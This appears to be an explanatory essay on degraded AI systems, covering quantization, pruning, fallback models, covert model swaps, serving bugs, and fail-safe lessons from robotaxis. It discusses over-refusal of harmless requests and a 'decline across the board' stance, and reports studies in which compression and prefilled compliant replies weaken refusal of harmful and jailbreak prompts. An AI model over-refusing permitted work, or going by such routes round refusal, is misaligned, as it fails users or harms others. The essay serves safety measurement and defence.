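# How an AI system should behave when its capability is degraded

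## What a degraded AI system is and what it could do about it

An AI system is degraded when it is less capable than the version its makers designed and tested. The cause can be deliberate, as when a company compresses a model to save memory, or accidental, as when a server miscalculates. Either way, someone has to decide whether the system should decline more requests, tell its users, pass the work to someone else, or carry on as before.

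Suppose a developer builds a study aid on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) anyone can download. The developer rents it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many companies hosting the model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service picks a host by price, speed, rate limits, reliability and whether the model's calls to outside tools are well formed. The list does not include the numerical precision at which the host runs the model. A student's question can therefore go to a host running 16-bit weights today and to one running a copy compressed to 4 bits tomorrow, under the same model name, and the student gets a fluent answer either way. OpenRouter warns that compressed copies "may exhibit degraded performance for certain prompts" and lets developers filter hosts by precision. The filter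 is off by default, and one of its permitted values is "unknown".

### What a system can lose

The 4-bit copy is quantized, meaning its weights are stored with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 values and four bits only 16, so the software rounds each weight to a much coarser scale, which changes some answers. The prompt stays the same, and models have no built-in sense of the change. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) found that existing models fail to report their own quantization, and the stock model in *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) denied having a precision.

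In pruning, engineers remove parts of the network by setting individual weights to zero or cutting out whole layers. They often do some retraining afterwards to recover part of the lost capability. Again, the prompt is unchanged and contains no mention of the pruning.

A fallback model replaces the whole network. Under an earlier 2026 policy for GPT-5.5, OpenAI let Plus and Go subscribers to ChatGPT send 160 messages every three hours, then switched their chats to a "mini" version until the limit reset. For GPT-6, OpenAI states only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" once a user reaches the limit on Thinking, the mode that reasons at length before answering. The smaller model continues a conversation in which a stronger model wrote the earlier answers, and it cannot reliably detect the switch unless the software adds a note. It may also be working normally, in which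 case it has no fault of its own to detect even though the service has degraded.

Some hosts secretly swap in a model that is cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a host can save money by billing for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and serving the 70-billion one or a heavily quantized copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the resellers. Of 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests), 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its replies to chosen prompts. Such tests are probabilistic, and a low exam score alone does not show which model was running.

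Users are unlikely to spot a partial swap, in which only some requests go to a substitute model, from any single reply. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes an audit that scores 200 replies by how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it, after allowing for legitimate differences in settings. When a tenth of requests went to a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the advertised model's immediate predecessor, it never detected the substitution. The audit also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

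A language model can lose working memory while its weights stay intact. The model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps intermediate results for each one in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. KV-cache compression discards the entries that a scoring rule ranks as unimportant. It can easily discard the entries for a passage that a later question depends on, and then, according to *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026), the model tends to fabricate an answer. Truncation is a cruder method that cuts the text itself, usually the oldest part. Neither method leaves a mark in the remaining text unless the software inserts one.

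Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a related loss of memory in Claude Code, its programming tool. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. The model kept editing code "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

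Claude Code has also run with a reduced thinking budget, a lower limit on how much the model reasons before it answers. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model only slightly less intelligent, with much less delay. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Claude Code sends the effort level as a setting alongside the request, so the text of the conversation might not mention it.

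Lost tools are often easier for a model to notice. A model searches the web or runs code by writing a call, and if the tool is down, the software normally returns an error message that the model can read. The model sees no such error if the tools are lost before the request reaches it. For example, when none of a model's hosts supports tools, OpenRouter forwards the request anyway but ignores the developer's list of tools, so the model has no indication that the developer meant it to have any.

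Finally, the computation can go wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records one bug that worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's replies between August 5 and September 4, 2025, and a second that overlapped with it and also affected Claude Haiku 3.5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists the eventual findings: misrouted requests (16% of Sonnet 4's traffic in the worst hour), corrupted token generation and a compiler bug. Hosts of open models also introduce faults. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reports widespread differences between the developer's own service and third-party hosts, and traces many odd benchmark scores to misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

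Chips can fail too. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a processor producing incorrect results "without any hardware indication". These errors are rare on a single chip, but large models run on many chips. Even the software running the model may receive no error signal.

### Abstention, refusal, coverage and calibration

A model abstains when it declines to answer because its confidence in the answer is too low, as when it replies "I'm not sure" to a question about the date of an obscure medieval treaty. It refuses when it declines because the answer would do harm, as with a request to explain how to make a nerve agent, even if it could answer correctly. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, but researchers do not use the terms consistently. The survey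 *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals for potential harm.

Degradation gives a system a direct reason to abstain, because rounding a model's weights can make it lose facts such as the date of the treaty. The reason to refuse more is indirect. Rounding doesn't change how dangerous a nerve agent is, but a damaged model may be worse at recognising which requests are harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores through the resellers could fall about 0.23 points below the official service's or rise to nearly twice them, so a substitute won't necessarily err on the safe side.

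Inside a model, abstaining from unanswerable questions and refusing harmful requests are distinct but connected. Lim and colleagues recorded the activations (the numbers passing between a network's layers) of three models as they read answerable and unanswerable questions. For each of three question sets, they subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then extracted the component that the three differences shared. Adding this vector to the activations while a model wrote made it abstain on 78 to 100% of the questions from those sets that it had previously answered. Subtracting the vector suppressed abstention, as expected, but also made the models fail to decline 72 to 100% of harmful prompts in a separate test. Removing the vector's overlap with the direction for refusal weakened this effect in two models but did not eliminate it.

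This intervention was drastic, with a vector 65% as large as a typical activation for two of the three models. The experiment does not show that ordinary compression has a similar effect. Still, an engineer who adjusts a model to abstain less would be wise to check its refusals afterwards.

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions and abstains on 30, its coverage is 70%. If 63 of those 70 answers are right, its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90%. If it would also have got 12 of the other 30 right, abstaining on those 12 was over-abstention. Accuracy means little without coverage, since a model can avoid every error by answering nothing.

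Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and gets 40 right is well calibrated. If a compressed copy of that model gets only 30 right at the same stated confidence, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

"The system should be more cautious" is too vague to follow because it could mean several different things. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant for the maximum dose of a drug while the assistant is running on a fallback model. The assistant could abstain because it isn't sure of the figure. It could refuse because it treats dosage as a dangerous subject, which would be odd given that a nurse is asking. It could give the figure and disclose that a smaller model produced it. Or it could defer by passing the question to a pharmacist or a stronger model. If a designer asks for caution without choosing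 among these, the system may lecture the nurse about drug safety and be no more accurate than before.

### Who can act on a degradation

The model has the least information about its own degradation. It can abstain, hedge or ask for help, but it works from the text in its context, and most of the losses above don't show up in that text.

The serving software, which loads the model and handles requests, is much better placed to identify degradation and respond to it. It can record which model it loaded, at what precision, how much of the cache it discarded and whether the user has hit a limit. It could mention any of this in the prompt, show the user a notice or send the request elsewhere. But it has no record of faults it doesn't detect, such as silent corruption or its own bugs.

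Operators, the companies or people who deploy a system for users, decide in advance which degradations to accept. OpenAI lets the administrator of a ChatGPT workspace redirect automatically routed reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini. OpenRouter's customers can require a given precision, limit which hosts they use, or switch off backup hosts. OpenRouter warns that restricting hosts may significantly reduce the options for recovering a failed request, so an operator who sets a strict filter is in effect choosing to get no answer rather than a degraded one.

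Sometimes only the people who built the product can repair the damage. In the Claude Code episode, the losses came from changes to the tool itself, and the API that other programs use to reach the models was unaffected. The memory bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause.

### Three positions

One view is that a degraded system should decline more across the board. The tests that justified its release were run before it degraded, and if nobody can tell which answers are affected, a stricter rule for all of them at least doesn't rely on the damaged part to assess itself. But this can lose many correct answers. Suppose a compressed model would get 87 of 100 questions right. If its confidence carries no information about which ones, declining 20 questions loses about 17 correct answers to avoid about three wrong ones. The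 more informative its confidence is, the fewer correct answers it loses for each wrong one it avoids. Declining also offers no protection where stopping is itself dangerous, which is why engineers distinguish fail-safe designs, which go to a safe state such as a stop, from fail-operational ones, which must keep working.

The second position is to keep the same standard and have the system abstain more often as its confidence falls. An operator might require an 80% chance of being right before the system answers. If compression has cut the model's confidence about the treaty from 95% to 60%, the model now abstains on that question but still answers the ones it knows as well as before. Nobody has to know that the system is degraded, so the rule could in principle work even after a covert swap or a silent fault. However, it works only if the model's confidence remains well calibrated after the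 damage. The overconfident copy described earlier would clear the 80% bar on all 50 of its questions and give 20 wrong answers, when the operator was prepared to accept ten. A model that has lost the relevant passage from its cache and fabricates a substitute may fail the same way.

Others think the system should keep working and disclose that it is degraded. A student may prefer a weaker answer to none, and a nurse who knows that a smaller model produced a figure can look it up. Users still get the system's correct answers, and the person who bears the consequences decides whether to rely on them. But disclosure helps only if someone knows about the loss and the user can act on the information. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, it explained the change in the product and later added startup notices and a selector for switching back. Most users stayed on medium, the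 new default. Presumably some were content and others never looked, but the complaints that led to the reversal suggest that the notices were not enough. Telling the student that an answer comes from a 4-bit model would help even less. A useful notice would have to state how much worse the system now is at the kind of question the student is asking, which someone would have to measure first.

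## Measuring what the degradation has changed

To find out what the student's 4-bit copy of Llama has lost, an engineer has to test that copy. The published scores describe the 16-bit original, and rounding doesn't lower every score by a fixed amount. It is worth giving both versions the same exam and comparing the totals, but two versions with equal totals can still disagree on many of the questions.

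### Equal scores, different answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, after compression. The compressed models it tested mostly scored within 2 percentage points of their originals, but 5% or more of their answers had often flipped. Under one quantization scheme, 13.6% of answers flipped.

The total barely moves because answers that flip from right to wrong are offset by answers that flip from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models and found 145 in which accuracy was exactly equal to the original's. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the items had flipped. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 198 questions on one subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. After compression, it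 got 34 questions wrong that it had previously got right and 34 right that it had previously got wrong, so about a third of its results changed. This case is not typical, because exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a test this short and the compressed copy was an amateur one from 2023.

Flips matter to anyone who has learned where a model is reliable. Suppose a teacher finds that the original model is reliable on the French Revolution but weak on the Congress of Vienna, and advises the class accordingly. That advice may be wrong for the compressed copy even if both get the same overall score in history.

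*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that a developer can train another model to write better ones. Most of the preferences that quantization reversed were between replies with similar scores. The margin *m* is the difference between the two scores. If quantization adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the margin, the preference flips with probability Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ about 16% of the time, and a margin of two σ about 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 89 to 100% of flips had margins below two σ. One model reversed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

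The formula worked less well for general language models acting as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, because many decisions with wide margins flipped too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found flips among confident answers, though they were rarer. On one test, the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86 to 100% of the flips, depending on the number format. But one 4-bit copy also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident. An engineer can therefore find most flips by retesting only the close calls, but can't assume that every confident answer is unchanged.

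### When quality holds and refusal falls

A refusal can also be a close call. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines what happens when the serving software stores the KV cache in fewer bits. In its simplified account, the model refuses when an internal harmfulness score exceeds a threshold, and quantization adds noise to that score. The refusals at risk are those whose scores barely exceed the threshold. A refusal that clears it by more than 1.65 standard deviations of the noise has less than a 5% chance of flipping.

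An exam in history or medicine won't detect this because it contains no harmful requests. Many teams nevertheless check quality first and run safety tests only if quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models from four families. Most combinations used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at levels from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (about 2). Another 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights to 4 bits.

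Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's text matched reference answers, and refusal by its replies to a standard set of harmful requests. A row counted as a hidden danger if quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original while refusal fell by at least 10 points. Nine rows met this definition. A tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

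| Model | Format | Change in quality (BERTScore, points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
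| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The 8-point gains in BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference text, probably reflect a change of style, because rounding a model's weights is unlikely to make it that much better. A tougher quality test might have revealed something wrong with those copies. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama 3.2 3B, whose quality score hardly moved while its refusals fell by more than 20 points.

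Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers. No GGUF copy at Q5_K_M (about 5 bits) or above was a hidden danger, and refusal at those levels changed by less than 3 points. No copy at Q4_K_M, GGUF's usual 4-bit level, was a hidden danger either, but one of the six failed the study's wider checks. An operator therefore can't infer much about refusal from a "4-bit" label, because 4-bit methods had such different results.

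A correction formula would not make it reliable to infer changes in safety from changes in quality. Kadadekar compared each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and in every pair the two rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

Kadadekar also tested four possible internal warning signs in 17 copies of the models. Neither the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply nor the drift in its calibration separated the dangerous copies from the harmless ones. The internal direction associated with refusal was almost unchanged in every copy, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this happened in both safe and dangerous copies. For now, the way to find out whether a copy still refuses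 is to send it harmful requests and read the replies.

The evidence is limited because no model was larger than about 7 billion parameters and the tests were single English prompts. AI judges did the labelling, although a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 items, and its labels did not change the placement of any of the ten rows in the table. The size of the fall also depends on how one counts refusals. In Kadadekar's summary by format, which uses the first judge's labels, the largest change for Q3_K_S is 8.2 points, which would move that format's row below the 10-point threshold. The largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ are still above 50 points in that summary.

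### Pruned models

Pruning has reduced refusal as well. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, taking two of 16 layers from some and seven of 28 from another. Before pruning, the models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts. Afterwards they refused 29 to 51%, and the rate fell in every model family.

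The same models kept at most 7% of their original scores on tool calling and on arithmetic. Some of the replies that no longer counted as refusals may therefore have been useless to a would-be criminal. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities in a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The original model refused 39% of harmful requests and complied with 61%. After they pruned it by setting half of its weights to zero, it refused 22%, complied with 56% and gave incoherent replies to the remaining 22%. Counting only harmful replies would make the pruned model look slightly safer, even though it refused less often. A 4-bit copy stayed coherent,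 refused 34% and complied with 64%.

A combined safety score can also hide the change. Dhoka and colleagues calculated one by averaging the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones, for a score of about 0.73. After pruning and a short retraining run with no examples of refusal, it refused only 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, yet its score was still about 0.72.

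### Rounding compared with random noise

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 4-bit rounding can either weaken or strengthen refusal. This suggests that an operator cannot predict a loss of refusal from the amount of compression alone.

In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. An AI judge found that the original Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content for 18.0% of the requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%, an increase of about 6 points. Kaya also labeled a sample of the replies and found an increase of 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

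In the other test, the models began their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get round a model's refusals. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious but no better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

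Kaya then built copies with fake rounding errors. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the error that 4-bit rounding adds, so the real 4-bit copy has weights *W* + *E*. In some fake copies, Kaya shuffled the values of *E* among neighbouring weights, and in others, replaced *E* with random noise of the same overall size. For a "mirror" copy, Kaya reversed the sign of every error, giving weights *W* − *E*.

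The size of the damage alone did not determine the result, since these copies did not all behave like the real one. The random copies changed in both directions, with an average change close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama). The mirror copies changed in the opposite direction to the real ones, by −3.0 points for Qwen2.5 and +3.7 for Llama, though neither result was significant by itself. Scaling the error up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. Even at half the real error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, although its ability to predict ordinary text, the usual check on a compressed model, had barely changed.

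The pattern of rounding matters, so two 4-bit copies of one model can differ. Kaya found that AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5 but not the one in Llama, and that Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model. The six random copies per model give only a rough estimate. In Llama, the shuffled copies averaged about half the real shift, so the size of the rounding errors may explain part of it.

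Audits of quantized models contradict each other. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two used different prompts and different copies. Kaya also cites one audit that found some models refusing more after quantization, and another, of 66 quantized variants, in which no method was consistently the safest. The evidence supports testing each copy against its own original rather than assuming that compression generally makes models less safe.

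### Restoring caution before adding more

A degraded model may thus have become less cautious about harm without anyone choosing that. Suppose the original refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a compressed copy refuses 67. An operator who wants the degraded copy to be careful tells it to abstain whenever it is unsure. The copy now says "I don't know" to more factual questions, but it may still answer the 23 harmful requests it has stopped refusing, because it may be quite sure how to answer them.

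The simplest repair is to use a different copy, such as an 8-bit one if memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed a rate significantly after correction for the number of tests. Otherwise, a developer can briefly retrain the damaged model on examples that include refusals. In Dhoka and colleagues' experiments, this returned the combined safety score to 96–104% of the original in all four families. Retraining also restored the original's faults. Qwen2.5 1.5B went back to refusing unsafe prompts, but it also refused 59% of the harmless ones.

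Kaya's 4-bit Llama already refuses too many harmless requests, and a general instruction to be more careful could make a copy like it refuse even more. An operator can't tell which repair is needed, if any, before measuring both rates.

### Why a developer's own tests missed two faults

Compression is a deliberate change, so someone knows there is a new version to test, but when a service fault degrades a model, the developer may not know there is anything to measure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, which raised the share to a peak of 16% two days later.

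The effect on users was more concentrated than those percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

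Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that makes a mistake in a programming task and then corrects it still passes the test, even though the user has a worse experience. The evaluations were also noisy, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the fault had appeared.

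The compiler bug that overlapped with the misrouting was even harder to reproduce. It sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, depending on factors such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code, and thought Anthropic relied too heavily on evaluations of the whole model. Anthropic did add a test for unexpected characters after a third bug put Thai and Chinese text into English replies.

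In spring 2026, Anthropic found that, besides the lowered effort and the memory bug, a line added on April 16 to the instructions Claude Code sends to the model had made it worse at programming. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. Engineers detected it only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

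The memory bug went undetected partly because it affected only long-idle sessions, and partly because two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the public build. It did not say how many requests the spring faults affected, and neither postmortem reports whether refusal of harmful requests changed.

### A short measuring procedure

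These results suggest the following steps for anyone about to run a degraded system, or who suspects that they already are.

1. Choose prompts that resemble the product's real work, including tool calls and long conversations if it depends on them. Send them to the original and the degraded version with the same settings, through the same servers and software that handle users' requests.
2. Run the original against itself, after a restart and with a different number of requests in progress, to see how many answers change anyway. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts in the first test without a significant change in the overall rate, so a few flips prove nothing.
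3. Count the answers that broke and the answers that improved separately. If the changes are only noise, the two counts should be about equal. In Kaya's jailbreak test, Llama stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a split that chance would produce less than once in a million tries.
4. Send harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and report the two refusal rates separately. Put incoherent replies in a category of their own. Have a person read a sample, since Kaya's AI judge found harm in 21% of Qwen2.5's replies in the first test where Kaya found it in 38%.
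5. Use several hundred prompts for each rate. With 400, Kaya could measure a change to within about 4 points. Dhoka and colleagues' tests of 150 to 300 items left an uncertainty of about 10 points on each ability, too much to detect a modest loss.
6. Save the model's confidence in each answer, for a later check of whether it still matches accuracy.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the weights, the serving software or the prompt, and keep a smaller version running on the live service, where a routing fault like the one of August 2025 would show up.

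## Deciding whether stopping is safe

After engineers identify which capabilities a degraded system has lost, they still have to decide what it should do. Stopping can sometimes cause harm, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Designers of trains, aircraft and cars have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of their reasoning also applies to language models.

### Three ways to fail

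Railway engineers make signals fail-safe by designing them to turn red when there is a fault. In a common arrangement, a small current in the rails keeps the signal green. A train on that stretch of track diverts the current, and a broken wire or flat battery cuts it off. Either way, the signal turns red and the next train waits.

Airliners with electronic flight controls carry several computers because a pilot can't stop in mid-air. These systems are called fail-operational, because if one computer fails, the others keep the aircraft fully controllable. A car with a limp-home mode is fail-degraded, because after an engine fault it can finish the trip at reduced speed.

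Engineers have used these terms inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) gives them exact definitions. A safe state is one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A system's fault tolerance regime depends on whether it is in a safe state after a fault, whether it still does its job, and whether it does it as well as a fault-free system should.

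| Regime | In a safe state? | Still doing its job? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Normal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Below normal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | Any |

Each label applies only to a particular combination of faults and a particular part of the system. A car can be fail-operational when one sensor breaks and fail-unsafe when two do. Stolte and colleagues describe a car in which two electric motors steer the wheels. Motor A is fail-safe because it switches itself off when it develops a fault. If motor B can then do all the steering, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can do only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

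A language model can fail safely by abstaining and still leave the system that relies on it unsafe. For example, when a hospital's AI assistant declines to give a nurse the maximum dose of a drug, the hospital has failed safely only if the nurse can get the figure from a pharmacist or a reference book in time.

### What a fail-safe design needs

Stolte and colleagues cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's condition that a fail-safe system must be able to detect its failure, identify a safe state and reach it quickly. The railway signal meets all three requirements because losing the current turns it red. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state nearby. A car that has lost its cameras may have a safe state nearby, stopped on the hard shoulder, but no way to find the shoulder.

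Degraded language models often fail to detect their own degradation, since most of the losses described earlier leave no trace in the prompt. Even when the serving software detects the loss, stopping properly may require the ability the model has lost. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task by using tools) can't undo its file changes if it no longer has a record of which files it changed.

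Kopetz also points out that the safe state is a condition of the system being controlled, not of the computer. A flight computer that has shut down is harmless, but the aircraft may be in serious danger. Similarly, an agent that has stopped sending commands may have left a database in an inconsistent state.

### The minimal risk condition

Designers of driverless cars call their standard fallback the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 4 on SAE's scale of automation, the car has to reach this condition without relying on a human driver. Depending on what has failed, it might return to its depot, pull off the road or stop in its lane.

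Engineers disagree about whether a car stopped in a lane of fast traffic has reached a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the condition need not have the lowest possible risk, and that SAE's document excludes safety from its scope. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of the international standard ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them separate. They agree with the technical report, because the stopped car may still pose more risk than society accepts. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, also treat the minimal risk condition as only the least risky state available in the circumstances.

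A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes dividing "minimal risk condition" into two terms. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best stop the car can manage with whatever still works, including its driving software and sensors. The expected minimal risk condition is the stop that a properly working driving system would achieve with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane meets only the first definition, and the driving system has failed even though it made the best stop it could.

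Without this distinction, the post argues, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that can stop achieves it, and nothing separates Level 4 from Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over. The post acknowledges a practical weakness in the proposal. Someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

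Developers of AI agents could usefully distinguish the best stop an agent can manage from the stop expected of it. Suppose an agent loses access to its tools while reorganising a company's records. Halting immediately may be the best it can do, but the expected stop would leave the records usable. A developer who counts every halt as a safe failure won't notice when an agent falls short of the expected stop.

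### When a stopped car is the hazard

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects 11 reports of trouble with automated vehicles. In 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew heading there. During severe weather in the same city, several robotaxis pulled over as designed, but in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not move. The paper also mentions the city's December 2025 power cut, which stranded Waymo's cars.

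These cases show that stopping can create a hazard, but not how often it does. Five of the 11 reports come from a single hearing in the California legislature, one concerns a delivery robot, and some aren't about stopping, such as the car that drove away from police officers. Tandon and colleagues call the collection a small sample, and it has no count of the stops that prevented a crash. In San Francisco, emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and the fire department later raised the figure to 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, though they delayed and distracted crews.

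The North Beach incident shows the risk of many systems stopping for the same reason. Ten stalled cars can block traffic through a neighbourhood, where one would only be a nuisance. Similarly, if a host starts serving a faulty copy of a model and a thousand agents stop in the same minute, the people meant to take over will receive a thousand half-finished jobs at once.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. Koopman used reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and came to a stop in under two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, with the woman still underneath, the robotaxi started moving again to reach its minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about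 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's software responded to a collision by either keeping the car still or pulling out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. The choice therefore depended on the car's perception of the crash when that perception was worst. The software had already lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

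The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a check for faults before the crash would have found nothing wrong with the car. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably. A cruder safeguard ended the dragging. When the woman's body made a wheel spin, the software detected that the car was not moving as commanded and entered a degraded mode that gradually brought the car to a halt. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

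Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise later issued an update and said that, with it, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, when the US road safety regulator closed its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

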